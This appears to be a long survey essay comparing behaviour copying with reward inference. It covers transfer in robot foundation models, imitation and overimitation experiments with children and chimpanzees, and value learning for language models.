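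Pooling data across robots helped most when a robot had little data of its own. RT-1-X beat the original method on four of five small datasets, and its average success rate was 50 percent higher. Pooling could reduce performance when a robot already had plenty of data. On the Google robot's own tasks, RT-1 succeeded 92 percent of the time and RT-1-X only 73 percent. The larger RT-2-X reached 91 percent, so RT-1-X was probably too small to learn from so many robots at once.

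O'Neill and colleagues tested transfer between robots by giving the Google robot tasks that involved skills and objects missing from its own data but present in recordings of a different arm, the WidowX.

| Training data for RT-2 | Skills recorded on the WidowX | Unfamiliar objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Google robot only | 27.3% | 62% |
| Nine robots | 75.8% | 61% |
| Nine robots, without the main WidowX dataset | 42.8% | 54% |

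Removing the WidowX dataset eliminated about two thirds of the improvement, so the Google robot had learned mainly from demonstrations of the same skills by another robot. Data from other robots did not help with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, which RT-2 already handled fairly well. A smaller version of the model scored 48.7 percent on the WidowX skills with web pretraining and 0 percent without it. Every robot used in the trials had also appeared in the training data.

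### New rooms and objects

*Zero-shot* transfer means success without any data from the target situation. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that such a claim depends on what the researchers held out of training. For example, they might test a robot trained to wash up in a new kitchen, or test it on washing up for the first time in a kitchen where it trained on other tasks.

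Black and colleagues, at the company Physical Intelligence, tested their model, $\pi_{0.5}$, in three real homes that were not in the training data. The model controlled wheeled robots with two arms, which put dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket and loose items in a drawer. Many of these tasks took two to five minutes. The researchers ran ten trials of each task and report that the robots succeeded consistently in all three homes.

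The model first chooses a smaller task, $\hat\ell$, and then the actions for it:

$$\pi_\theta(a,\hat\ell\,|\,o,\ell)=\pi_\theta(a\,|\,o,\hat\ell)\;\pi_\theta(\hat\ell\,|\,o,\ell)$$

For example, if told to clean the bedroom, the model might choose "pick up the pillow". It can learn to make this choice from web data and spoken instructions, which contain no robot actions.

Black and colleagues also varied the number of locations in the training data from 3 to 104 while keeping the amount of data constant. The model generally performed better in mock homes it had never seen when it was trained on more locations. With 104 locations, it did about as well as a model trained on data from the test homes.

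Only 2.4 percent of the examples in the first phase of training showed wheeled robots doing household tasks. Removing the data from other robots significantly reduced performance. Removing the web data made no significant difference to the household tasks, but it made the robot worse at handling unfamiliar kinds of objects.

Some of the remaining failures involved unfamiliar drawer handles and cabinets that were physically hard to open. A new home usually changes how things look and where they are, but cups and pillows respond to a gripper in much the same way everywhere, so these tests changed the dynamics far less than a locked door would.

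### New tasks

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, treated people as another kind of robot. For each of four tasks, they recorded three to five hours of people doing the task while wearing cameras on their heads and wrists. A program tracked each hand's position and orientation, which stood in for the movements of a gripper. They trained $\pi_{0.5}$ on these recordings and on robot demonstrations of similar tasks.

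| Task | What only the human recordings showed | Robot data only | Robot and human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The test home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The test home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | Some of the objects | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting by color | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows give success rates, and the other two give scores for correctly placed objects. The egg task is the most relevant because it changed the goal. The robot could already put eggs in cartons, but its data didn't show that color mattered, so it placed them at random. More varied robot data did not fix this. The human recordings did, but they gave no benefit to models with little or no prior training on varied robot data. The policy learned the new goal from people without inferring an explicit reward.

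Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in $\pi_{0.7}$, tested whether Physical Intelligence's later model could follow instructions that contradicted the patterns in its training data. In that data, robots put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and moved food from the fridge to the microwave. The researchers told the model to do the reverse. $\pi_{0.7}$ did much better than earlier models, which often repeated the behaviour from the training data instead.

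To move food back to the fridge, the policy needed a second model, which generates an image of what the cameras should see a few seconds later. The policy then has to find actions that lead to that image, which Ai and colleagues liken to inverse dynamics.

At first, the robot needed a person's help with longer tasks. It failed when asked only to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, but it could load the potato when someone talked it through the steps, such as opening the air fryer and picking up the potato. The researchers then trained the part of the system that chooses smaller tasks on these spoken instructions. Afterwards the robot did about as well without help, although nobody had ever moved its arms through the task.

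*Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li Yuan, 2026) describes a demonstration by Generalist AI in which a robot changed its method to suit a new tool. Researchers taught the robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana, and the robot swept with that. When they gave it a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto the pan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. A planner rewarded for getting blocks into the bowl might have done the same. But the company ran the demonstration itself, and the article gives no success rate.

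### New tasks for a familiar robot

A model can also be tested on a robot from its training data, using tasks that the data shows only on other robots. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports such a test with a pair of small arms, a pair of larger arms and a humanoid. Models trained on a single robot's data did poorly, and the model trained on data from all three did significantly better. The humanoid had the least data and gained the most from the other robots' data. A training method for aligning the robots' movements helped the humanoid less than the others, perhaps because its body was so different.

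Ai and colleagues ran a harder test on their model, which had learned to fold shirts from recordings made mostly on small, light arms. They tested it on folding a shirt with two UR5e arms, which are longer and heavier and stand at the sides of the table. The training data included recordings of UR5e arms, but none that showed them folding laundry.

For comparison, ten experienced operators tried the same task by remote control. They had an average of 375 hours of practice on various robots but had never folded a shirt with these arms.

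| | Task progress | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.7}$ | 85.6% | 80% |
| Human operators, first attempts | 90.9% | 80.6% |

The robot also used a different technique. On the small arms, people often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but on the UR5e, $\pi_{0.7}$ grasped the cloth from directly above, which suits the larger arms better. Replaying the original movements would not have produced this grasp. The model may have learned it from the UR5e's other tasks, but still had to use it in the right place.

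Even a small change of body can matter. *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a test with two arms, Piper and Piper-X, that have the same sensors and the same number of joint readings. Because the input format does not distinguish the arms, HoloBrain-0.5 also receives a description of the robot's joints and their geometry, which is information about the new body that a plain clone lacks.

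### Robots absent from training

The best results for entirely new robots come from simulations. *OmniAct* (2026) tested policies on 2,000 episodes with robot bodies excluded from training. Its own policy succeeded 63.0 percent of the time, 5.1 points more than the next best. It scored 64.7 percent on the types of task that OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra also attempted, while GPT-6 Astra scored 41.1 percent with the same number of steps. When one solution failed, GPT-6 Astra kept trying others, but it remained 9.9 points behind even with twice as many steps.

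*Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026) reports a larger difference between methods on five unfamiliar simulated arms. General-purpose vision-language-action models almost never succeeded, and methods designed for transfer between robots had average success rates of at most 33.0 percent. The paper's own policy averaged 80.2 percent and scored at least 71.0 percent on every arm.

That policy takes as input the task's constraints and the positions of objects relative to the gripper, rather than joint angles. As with the ant that learned from a moving point, the engineers had already decided which parts of the situation should carry over. The result shows that a policy can transfer very well when engineers choose those parts correctly.

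A robot's appearance can also make transfer harder. *Cloak* (2026) argues that the main obstacle is that a new gripper looks different in the camera images, so it hides the gripper from the policy. It also notes that an earlier system, RDT2, transferred to new arms only when they carried the gripper used in training.

### Does this refute the old argument?

$\pi_{0.5}$ tidied unfamiliar homes, and $\pi_{0.7}$ folded a shirt with much heavier arms, though neither inferred a reward from the demonstrations and planned with it. Arora and Doshi had expected that even slightly noisier movements would probably make a learned policy unusable. The two robot results refute the strong claim that copied behavior can't work after a substantial change, but they don't show whether an inferred reward would have transferred better.

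A defender of rewards can reply that the training data already covered most of what changed. The ablations largely support this. The gains from 104 locations and from the WidowX recordings both came from relevant experience. When Ai and colleagues retrained $\pi_{0.7}$ without the 20 percent of its data that had the most varied tasks, it did much worse on new tasks than a version trained without a random 20 percent. They acknowledge that they can't always tell whether a task is really new, since a similar movement may appear in the data under another name.

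But this reply explains how copying transfers, and isn't evidence that it doesn't. The proofs and simulations showed that inferring rewards also requires varied demonstrations. If a company can record demonstrations in enough homes for a policy to work in a new one, the policy is useful even if it would fail in an entirely different environment. The reply is stronger for rare situations, where nobody has recorded anything similar.

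A new robot usually needs some data of its own. In Kareer and colleagues' table-clearing task, human recordings and 400 demonstrations on a different robot both helped, but neither was as good as data from the target robot. In the egg and dresser tasks, human data were nearly as good. *RoboColosseum* (2026) describes two widely used models, Octo and OpenVLA, as policies that engineers can adapt to new settings, in OpenVLA's case with demonstrations from the target. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) invites customers to upload data and fine-tune its models for their own robots.

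The simulated results on unfamiliar arms show that this isn't always necessary. A robot with a learned reward usually needs data too, since it has to practise with its new body.

The third reply is that the instructions supply the goal. I think this matters most of the three to the original argument, because it changes what has been copied.

An instruction such as "put the dishes in the sink" describes an outcome, so it applies to any kitchen and any robot with a gripper. Ng and Russell expected rewards to carry over to new environments for much the same reason. Here the user states the goal, so the robot doesn't have to infer it. The reversed tasks support this explanation, because $\pi_{0.7}$ changed its behavior when only the instruction changed. In the fridge task, however, the instruction was not enough without an image of the desired outcome.

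In the egg experiment, the robot learned from recordings that color mattered, so instructions are not the only source of goals. Demonstrations also convey preferences that nobody puts into words, such as setting a plate down gently. A policy can copy that care in familiar situations. It is harder to predict whether the policy would be as careful with an unfamiliar object, because the instruction doesn't mention care and the policy has no separate record of why the demonstrators were careful.

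### Adding learned values after imitation

Copying alone tends to limit a robot to the skill of its demonstrators. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, therefore added reinforcement learning to a vision-language-action model. The robot attempts a task, and people label each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes step in to correct it. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. The program uses these predictions to calculate the *advantage* of each action:

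$$A(o_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'}+V(o_{t+N})\Big]-V(o_t)$$

Suppose each step gives a reward of -1, and the network predicts that a shirt needs 200 more steps. After 50 steps of folding, it predicts only 100 more. The advantage is $-50-100+200=50$, because the robot is 50 steps ahead of the original prediction. The program labels an action good if its advantage is high enough, then trains the policy on all the data with this label as an extra input. At deployment, the robot runs the policy with the label set to good.

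On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

These gains show that feedback can improve a copied policy but are not evidence for IRL, because people supplied the reward by labeling the outcomes. The learned values also depend on the robot. A slower arm would need more steps to fold the same shirt, so the predictions would need correcting even though the goal had not changed.

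Ai and colleagues later trained $\pi_{0.7}$ to copy recordings that included attempts by specialist policies trained with reinforcement learning, with labels for speed, quality and mistakes. The single general model matched the specialists' performance and completed more laundry and boxes per hour. It did worse when the researchers removed either those attempts or the labels.

### The missing comparison with inferred rewards

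Companies mostly compare a new model with their own earlier models or with versions trained on less data. These comparisons can show that pooling data from different robots helps or that web data matter. Like the tests of robot reward models, however, they include no matched comparison between copying a policy and inferring a reward, so they cannot show that copying transfers better.

The companies also chose the tasks and did the scoring. Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60 to 80 percent for unfamiliar tasks or task-robot pairings, compared with over 90 percent for many familiar ones. Those figures come from tasks such as folding shirts and using kitchen appliances, and provide little evidence of how the policies would handle a change that makes every demonstrated method fail.

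The UR5e shirt test could provide a fairer comparison. One team could use the copied policy unchanged. Another could start with the same policy, infer a reward from the same folding recordings and let the arms practise for ten hours. A third could spend those ten hours collecting new demonstrations for the policy to copy. If the researchers then disabled a joint and gave each team the same amount of extra time on the robot, they could measure how much of any advantage came from the inferred reward and how much from practice.

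## Experiments on copying in children, adults and other animals

For more than a century, psychologists have studied how people and other animals learn by watching one another. Many of their experiments test whether the observer copies the demonstrator's actions or pursues the same result in its own way. Children and chimpanzees can do both, so they can also show what makes a learner favor one over the other.

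Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, define *imitation* as copying the form of an action and *emulation* as trying to reproduce its result. If someone opens a stiff jar by warming the lid and twisting it with a cloth, an imitator does the same, while an emulator might try to loosen the lid by tapping it with a spoon.

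In *goal emulation*, the observer adopts the demonstrator's goal and finds its own way to reach it, which requires something like inferring a reward. But an observer who already wanted to open a jar may learn only that warming the lid loosens it, which is a fact about the environment's dynamics. *Overimitation* means copying steps that visibly do nothing, such as stroking the jar with a feather before opening it.

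### Completing a failed attempt

When an observer copies a successful demonstration, researchers often can't tell whether the observer understood the goal, because copying the action also produces the result. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, therefore showed some infants an adult who failed. Forty 18-month-olds, ten in each group, received five unfamiliar objects, including a dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard. Some infants saw the adult pull it apart, and others saw his hand slip off the end three times.

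| What the infants saw | Average number of intended acts completed, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 3.8 |
| Failed attempts | 4.0 |
| The adult handling the objects in other ways | 1.0 |
| No demonstration | 1.2 |

The infants learned as much from watching failed attempts as from watching successful ones. Those who saw the failures took only about 5 seconds to complete an act, compared with 4 for those who saw it succeed, so they probably didn't discover the acts by trial and error. If they had only copied the movements they saw, they would have let their hands slip off the dumbbell as the demonstrator's did.

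Meltzoff then showed 60 other infants a failed attempt on the dumbbell, made either by a person or by a machine whose pincers slipped off in the same way. Sixty percent of the infants who watched the person pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10 percent of those who watched the machine. Meltzoff concludes that infants attribute goals to people but not to objects. However, no group saw the machine succeed, so the infants may instead have been unwilling to copy a machine.

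Infants of this age also copy actions that have no evident goal. For the third group in the table, the adult did arbitrary things such as pushing the ends of the dumbbell inwards. Nine of the ten infants copied at least one of these actions, and on average they copied 2.6 of the five.

### The lamp and the forehead

Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) tested whether 14-month-olds consider why a demonstrator used an odd method. In their experiment, described in *What's Special about Human Imitation*, a woman turned on a light by bending down and pressing it with her forehead. When her hands were free on the table, infants copied the head movement. When a cloth covered her upper body and hands, as if she were cold, the infants used their own hands instead.

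The usual explanation, *rational imitation*, is that infants infer the woman had a reason to use her head when her hands were free, but had no choice when they were occupied. In the second case, an infant with free hands can do better by using them. Of the infant experiments, this one comes closest to a change in dynamics, because the learner can take an action that the demonstrator could not.

*Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants* reports a replication with the same pattern. Ten of 14 infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free, compared with 4 of 14 when the adult's hands were occupied. All the infants also touched the lamp with their hands, so the head touch did not replace the hand touch.

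The same paper argues for a simpler explanation, that the sight of the adult's occupied hands distracts infants from the head movement. When infants could get used to that sight first, 11 of 15 copied the head touch. Rational imitation doesn't predict this increase, since the adult still couldn't use her hands. In the reverse test, the researchers added a distraction to the hands-free version, and 8 of 15 infants copied the head touch, which is statistically compatible with either original rate.

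Paulus and colleagues (2011) proposed another explanation, that infants copy an action if their own posture resembles the adult's and the action has an effect. An infant may need its hands on the table to lean forward, so an adult who leans the same way is easier to copy. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, replied that other explanations also fit those results.

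A later study of 16-month-olds, *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, did not find the original pattern. Ten of 20 infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands were covered, and 4 of 10 did when the hands were visible. These groups are too small to rule out a moderate difference. Still, the claim that infants reason about the adult's constraints has much weaker support than Meltzoff's finding that infants complete an adult's failed attempts.

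### One box, clear or opaque

Horner and Whiten gave chimpanzees and children the same puzzle. A person poked a stick into a hole in the top of a box, then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out a reward. A barrier inside the box made the first step useless. The chimpanzees and children could see the barrier if the box was clear but not if it was opaque.

Twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged 3 and 4 in Scotland tried both boxes. Half of each group began with the opaque one. The table shows the median percentage of pokes that went into the useless hole.

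| Learners | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees that started with the opaque box copied the useless step, then largely dropped it once they could see inside. Those that started with the clear box mostly continued to skip the step when the box was opaque, apparently still using what they had learned about how it worked. The children copied the step with both boxes.

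The chimpanzees wanted the food themselves, so they needed only to understand the mechanism, not to infer what the person wanted. In separate tests, they usually chose a rake that would touch the food over one that would miss it, and a rake with a clear path over one behind a barrier.

The children may have understood the box and copied the useless step anyway. The experimenter told them to do whatever they thought necessary and left the room, but children in a pilot study had said they thought the game was about copying. Horner and Whiten suspect that children pay more attention to actions than chimpanzees do, and that seeing the useless step repeatedly made it look deliberate. They cite an earlier study in which 3-year-olds left out a useless action after the demonstrator had said "Oops".

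### Why children copy useless steps

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tried to stop children from copying such steps. They first trained 3- to 5-year-olds on familiar containers. The experimenter might tap a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and he praised children who said the feather was unnecessary. He then used a sequence that included a useless step to take a toy turtle out of a largely transparent puzzle object, and left the child alone to get the turtle out.

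The children still performed the useless steps much more often than children who had seen no demonstration. Many continued after the experimenter told them the study was over and, apparently in a hurry, asked them to check whether the turtles were back inside. With one of the three objects, the children then performed the useless steps less often, but still four times as often as those who had seen no demonstration. Directly warning another group not to do anything "silly and extra" made no significant difference.

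Lyons and colleagues conclude that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as causes of the result. In their test, an adult demonstrated a useless step on one half of an object and a useful step on the other half. Children often copied the useless step when a connector joined the halves. When a gap separated them, children did not perform the useless step significantly more often than children who had seen no demonstration. If they had copied only to be sociable, the gap should not have mattered.

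The children also copied less literally than the word "overimitation" suggests. One object had a basket that the adult turned for no reason, sometimes using an awkward handle. Of the children who copied the turn after seeing the awkward method, 78 percent found an easier way to turn the basket. They copied the step but not the exact movement, much as a state-matching robot follows a path using its own actions.

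The choice of tool may contribute to the mistake. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* cites a study in which children copied less when the useless and useful steps involved different tools. Horner and Whiten's demonstrator used the same stick for both steps.

Older children may know that a step is pointless and copy it anyway. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, 62 percent of the children copied at least one unnecessary action with familiar objects, and copying increased with age. Children who had copied an action later rated it as sillier than those who hadn't, which suggests they didn't believe it was necessary. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe a social explanation, that children think the demonstration shows the proper way to do something, which everyone should follow. Young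 children may copy steps with unfamiliar objects because they believe the steps are necessary, while older children may copy steps with familiar objects for this social reason.

Copying everything can also make sense when the observer doesn't know which steps matter. Suppose a step takes 5 seconds, and leaving out a necessary step wastes a minute. Copying the step saves time on average if the chance that it's necessary is greater than 1 in 12. The learner can drop useless steps later, an approach that *Social Learning in the Real-World* calls "copy-all, refine later". That study found overimitation in both adults and children who didn't know they were taking part in an experiment.

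Dropping the apparently useless steps would be a mistake when learning conventions. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* points out that faithful copying helps children learn customs and rituals that they could hardly work out alone. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation*, give the example of a kettle that must stand in an exact spot and face a particular direction, so a child who infers only that it belongs on the table has missed part of the goal.

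Marin and colleagues also warn that most overimitation experiments reveal little about this kind of learning. The vast majority use a puzzle box, and researchers typically record only whether a child copied a step. If the demonstrator taps three times, a child who taps once and a child who taps five times get the same score, although both would be wrong in a prayer that requires three repetitions.

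### Do chimpanzees copy actions?

Late in the twentieth century, many researchers described chimpanzees as emulators and children as imitators. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* still makes a similar distinction, saying that chimpanzees watch how a tool affects an object and then work out their own technique, while people copy techniques more closely. *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning* (2005) found that chimpanzees mainly reproduced the results of demonstrations, while children often reproduced the actions.

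Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2010), in *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings*, put peanuts in a tube, where chimpanzees could float them within reach by spitting water into it. Some chimpanzees saw a full demonstration, and others saw a person pour water in from a bottle. A chimpanzee that starts spitting after watching someone pour cannot have copied the spitting, but it could have learned from the pouring that water raises the peanuts.

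Chimpanzees can copy actions too. In Horner and Whiten's experiment, the person either lifted the door or slid it aside. Chimpanzees that had seen it lifted went on to lift it a median of 96 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for those that had seen it slid. *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development* describes experiments in which researchers trained apes to copy gestures on request and then tested them on new ones. The apes could copy the new gestures, though less accurately than children. The paper also describes a young chimpanzee that made nut-cracking movements while watching an older one, though it had no hammer or nut.

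*Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* explains skeptics' reply to the door result. In experiments with two methods, chimpanzees typically invent both without a demonstration, so seeing one method might only draw their attention to something they could already do. Horner and Whiten's figures are consistent with this, since chimpanzees that had seen the door slid still lifted it a third of the time. This explanation works less well for the chimpanzees that put grass in their ears after a group member did so.

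The difference between the species is therefore probably one of degree. *Emulation, imitation, over-imitation and the scope of culture for child and chimpanzee* questions the older division because groups of chimpanzees can copy and maintain local traditions. But overimitation does seem to distinguish people from other primates so far, since researchers have found it in human adults and several cultures but not in non-human primates (*Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*).

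Animals other than primates can copy actions. In *Third-party imitation is not restricted to humans*, macaws copied arbitrary movements that produced no result they could have emulated instead.

### Switching between copying and goal inference

Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty (2019), in *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning*, designed a game in which copying and goal inference lead to different choices. Participants watched another person choose between slot machines that paid out green, blue or red tokens. Only one color was worth money at a time, and it changed without warning. The other person knew which color it was, but the participants had to work it out. They could see each machine's odds, which might look like this:

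| Machine | Green | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| B | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 5% | 75% |

One machine was unavailable on each turn. Suppose the person chooses A over B. The valuable color must be green, because B offers better odds of both blue and red. On the next turn, A is unavailable and the participant has to choose between B and C. A participant who has inferred the goal picks C, which has better odds of green than B. One who copies picks whichever of the two the person chose most recently, which could be B if the person last chose it when blue was valuable.

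Charpentier and colleagues modeled each participant's choices as a mixture:

$$P(a)=\omega_t P_{\text{goal}}(a)+(1-\omega_t)P_{\text{copy}}(a)$$

Here $P_{\text{goal}}(a)$ and $P_{\text{copy}}(a)$ are the probabilities of choosing machine $a$ under each strategy, and $\omega_t$ is the weight on goal inference at turn $t$. If goal inference gives C a probability of 0.8, copying gives it 0.1, and the weight is 0.6, the participant chooses C with probability 0.52. The weight rises when goal inference becomes more reliable relative to copying.

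Researchers tested the model on two groups of 30 people. The table shows how accurately each model predicted the choices of participants whose data was not used to fit it.

| Model | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference only | 68.3% | 67.9% |
| Copying only | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| Mixture weighted by the reliability of both | 76.5% | 74.9% |
| Mixture with simpler copying | 76.5% | 76.2% |

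In the first group, the average weight on goal inference was 0.60 when the valuable color changed often and the odds were clear. It fell to 0.47 when the color was stable and the odds were closer together, at 50, 30 and 20 percent. In the second group, the corresponding weights were 0.55 and 0.43. People therefore shifted between the strategies as the model predicted, but only moderately.

The researchers also scanned participants' brains during the game. The published version, *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation* (2020), reports that the reliability of goal inference correlated with activity in three regions, including the temporoparietal junction, which is involved in thinking about other people's minds. These correlations don't show that the regions control the choice of strategy.

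A signal for the reliability of copying appeared in the first group but not the second. Charpentier and colleagues then tried the simpler mixture, in which people copy only the latest available choice and the weight depends only on how reliable goal inference is. It predicted choices at least as well in both groups, but they designed it after seeing all the data. In *Arbitrating Computational Models of Observational Learning*, Gonzalez and Chang also question whether the model would apply outside this game.

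The game's rules imply that copying is almost as good as goal inference while the valuable color stays the same, and copying doesn't require looking at the odds. Suppose green stays valuable, the unavailable machine varies at random, and the other person chooses A whenever possible and C otherwise. A participant who repeats the latest available choice then picks the better machine eight times out of nine. The participant errs only when A and C are available and the other person had to choose C on the previous turn. When the valuable color changes, older choices can mislead the copier, but goal inference can often identify the new color from one or two choices.

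The odds also affected how much people could gain from inferring the goal. Choosing the better machine instead of the worse one raises the chance of a valuable token by an average of 47 percentage points with the clear odds in the table, but by only 20 points with the closer odds arranged in the same way. People may therefore have relied less on goal inference because they had less to gain from it, not because it was less reliable.

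### Actions, values and beliefs

*Representational Exchange in Human Social Learning* (Wu, Vélez and Cushman, 2022) distinguishes between copying someone's actions, inferring their values and inferring their beliefs. Suppose a colleague leaves the office by the side exit. An observer could simply follow her, or could infer that she wants to reach the station or that she believes the main entrance is locked.

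The observer can use the inferred value on any route to the station, and can use the inferred belief about the building to avoid the main entrance without trying it first. The robot at the locked door could likewise learn about the lock by watching someone familiar with it, as long as that person is right.

*Representational exchange in social learning*, by the same three researchers, describes a trade-off between saving computation and getting a flexible result. Copying takes little thought, but an inferred goal can guide the observer when the old action no longer works. The researchers propose that people switch between these strategies and combine what they learn from each. For example, a new employee might copy a colleague's routine on the first day and work out the reasons for it later.

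The puzzle-box experiments are weak tests of this trade-off because copying a useless step took the children only a few seconds and never prevented them from getting the reward. If researchers changed the box after the demonstration so that the useless step locked the door, they could see whether children stopped copying it once it kept them from the reward.

People also differ in which strategy they prefer. In *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning*, Charpentier, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied how people combine their own experience with what they see others do. Many participants shifted towards whichever source had been predicting better, but others did not.

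*Whom do we prefer to learn from in observational reinforcement learning* found that most participants preferred to watch a partner who consistently chose well, but some preferred one who chose more erratically. The researchers suggest that the first group relied more on copying choices, which works better when the partner is consistent. The second group may have relied more on learning from the partner's rewards. An erratic partner tries more of the options, including bad ones, so an observer can learn more about what each is worth.

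## Language models and the extension of human intent to new cases

Suppose a travel assistant learns from a thousand bookings in which human agents always chose the cheapest flight. A customer then needs to get to a funeral, and the cheapest flight lands after the service. An assistant that copies the pattern books that flight, and so does one that infers that customers want to save money. An assistant that infers that customers want to arrive in time, and cheaply if possible, books one that arrives before the service. But every flight in the records arrived in time, so the records fit both goals equally well.

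In most of the robot experiments, the researchers had a true reward or a clear test of success, such as whether a shirt was folded. For many requests to a language model, nobody has written such a test, and the right response depends on what people would want in a case that no one has demonstrated.

### Learning what a person wants

Stuart Russell proposes that a machine should treat a person's goal as something it doesn't fully know and keep learning about it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which he co-wrote, formalizes this idea as a game between a person and a robot. Both players receive the person's reward, which depends on a quantity $\theta$ that only the person knows. The robot starts with probabilities for the possible values of $\theta$ and updates them as it watches the person act.

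This setup avoids two problems with ordinary IRL. A robot that watches people in the morning might infer a desire for coffee and wrongly adopt it as its own. IRL also assumes that the person acts efficiently, as if the robot weren't there, but someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare coffee is.

In their example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, with every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta = 0.49$, an expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that staples are worth more and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1 in total, the robot can learn that the two are about equally valuable and make 50 of each, worth 50. Teaching the robot this way produces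 more total value when $1 + 50 > 92(1-\theta)$ and $1 + 50 > 92\,\theta$, which holds for $\theta$ between about 0.45 and 0.55.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person who steered a robot around a grid to show it which places were valuable. Across 500 random rewards, robots did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after expert demonstrations. The simulated teacher knew how the robot would interpret each move, which a real person usually wouldn't.

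Once the teaching stops, the best robot in this model plans for the average value of $\theta$. In the inverse reward design example, planning for the average reward sent the robot across the lava. Uncertainty is therefore most useful while the robot can still ask questions. The travel assistant could ask when the customer has to arrive, but only if it has considered that arrival time might matter.

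### What demonstrations contain

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) applies the usual argument for inferring rewards to language models.

One argument for copying is that it is hard to put everything that matters into a reward. For example, a good travel agent might avoid cheerful language when writing to someone who is grieving. A policy trained on the agent's messages can pick up this habit even if nobody lists tact among the goals, while a reward that scores only price and arrival time omits it.

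Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) similarly observe in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* that experts can often recognize a good answer without being able to specify how to score it, so they train a model to infer the score from examples. Unstated standards are therefore a reason to learn from demonstrations, but not necessarily by copying them.

### Mistakes and preferences

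To infer people's goals from their behavior, a learner has to separate what they want from their mistakes. Suppose Ann always books 40-minute connections and often misses the second flight. She might value a short journey enough to accept the risk, or she might underestimate how long it takes to cross an airport. Both explanations predict the same bookings, but an assistant should book longer connections only if the second is right.

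Paul Christiano made this argument in a 2015 essay, *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard*. He assumes the learner has unlimited computing power and a complete record of what the person would do in every situation. The learner can then predict the person perfectly, but acting on those predictions only reproduces the person's choices, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the learner needs a model of the person's mistakes, and accurate predictions don't show which choices were mistakes.

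Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a related result in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They model a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, the process that turns the reward into behavior, including any biases. The learner observes only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. The reward-planner pair in each of the four rows below produces Ann's bookings.

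| Planner | Reward | What Ann thinks of 40-minute connections |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the best option | 1 for whatever Ann does, 0 for anything else | She wants them |
| Always chooses the worst option | −1 for whatever Ann does, 0 for anything else | She wants to avoid them |
| Ignores the reward | 0 for everything | She doesn't care |
| Underestimates walking times | Short journeys, but only if she arrives | She would prefer longer ones |

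Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. Let $K$ be the length of the shortest program that describes something. A planner and a reward together determine the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the first three pairs needs only the policy and a few fixed instructions. If $(p_0,R_0)$ is one of those three pairs and $c$ is a constant, then

$$K(p,R)\;\ge\;K(\pi)-c \qquad\text{and}\qquad K(p_0,R_0)\;\le\;K(\pi)+c$$

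The three absurd explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. The fourth is probably longer because it has to describe Ann's biases and her preferences separately, but these inequalities don't prove that it is longer.

The identifiability proofs avoided this problem by assuming a known planner. Without that assumption, even demonstrations in many environments do not identify the reward, because reversing both the reward and the planner's response to it leaves the predicted behavior the same in every environment.

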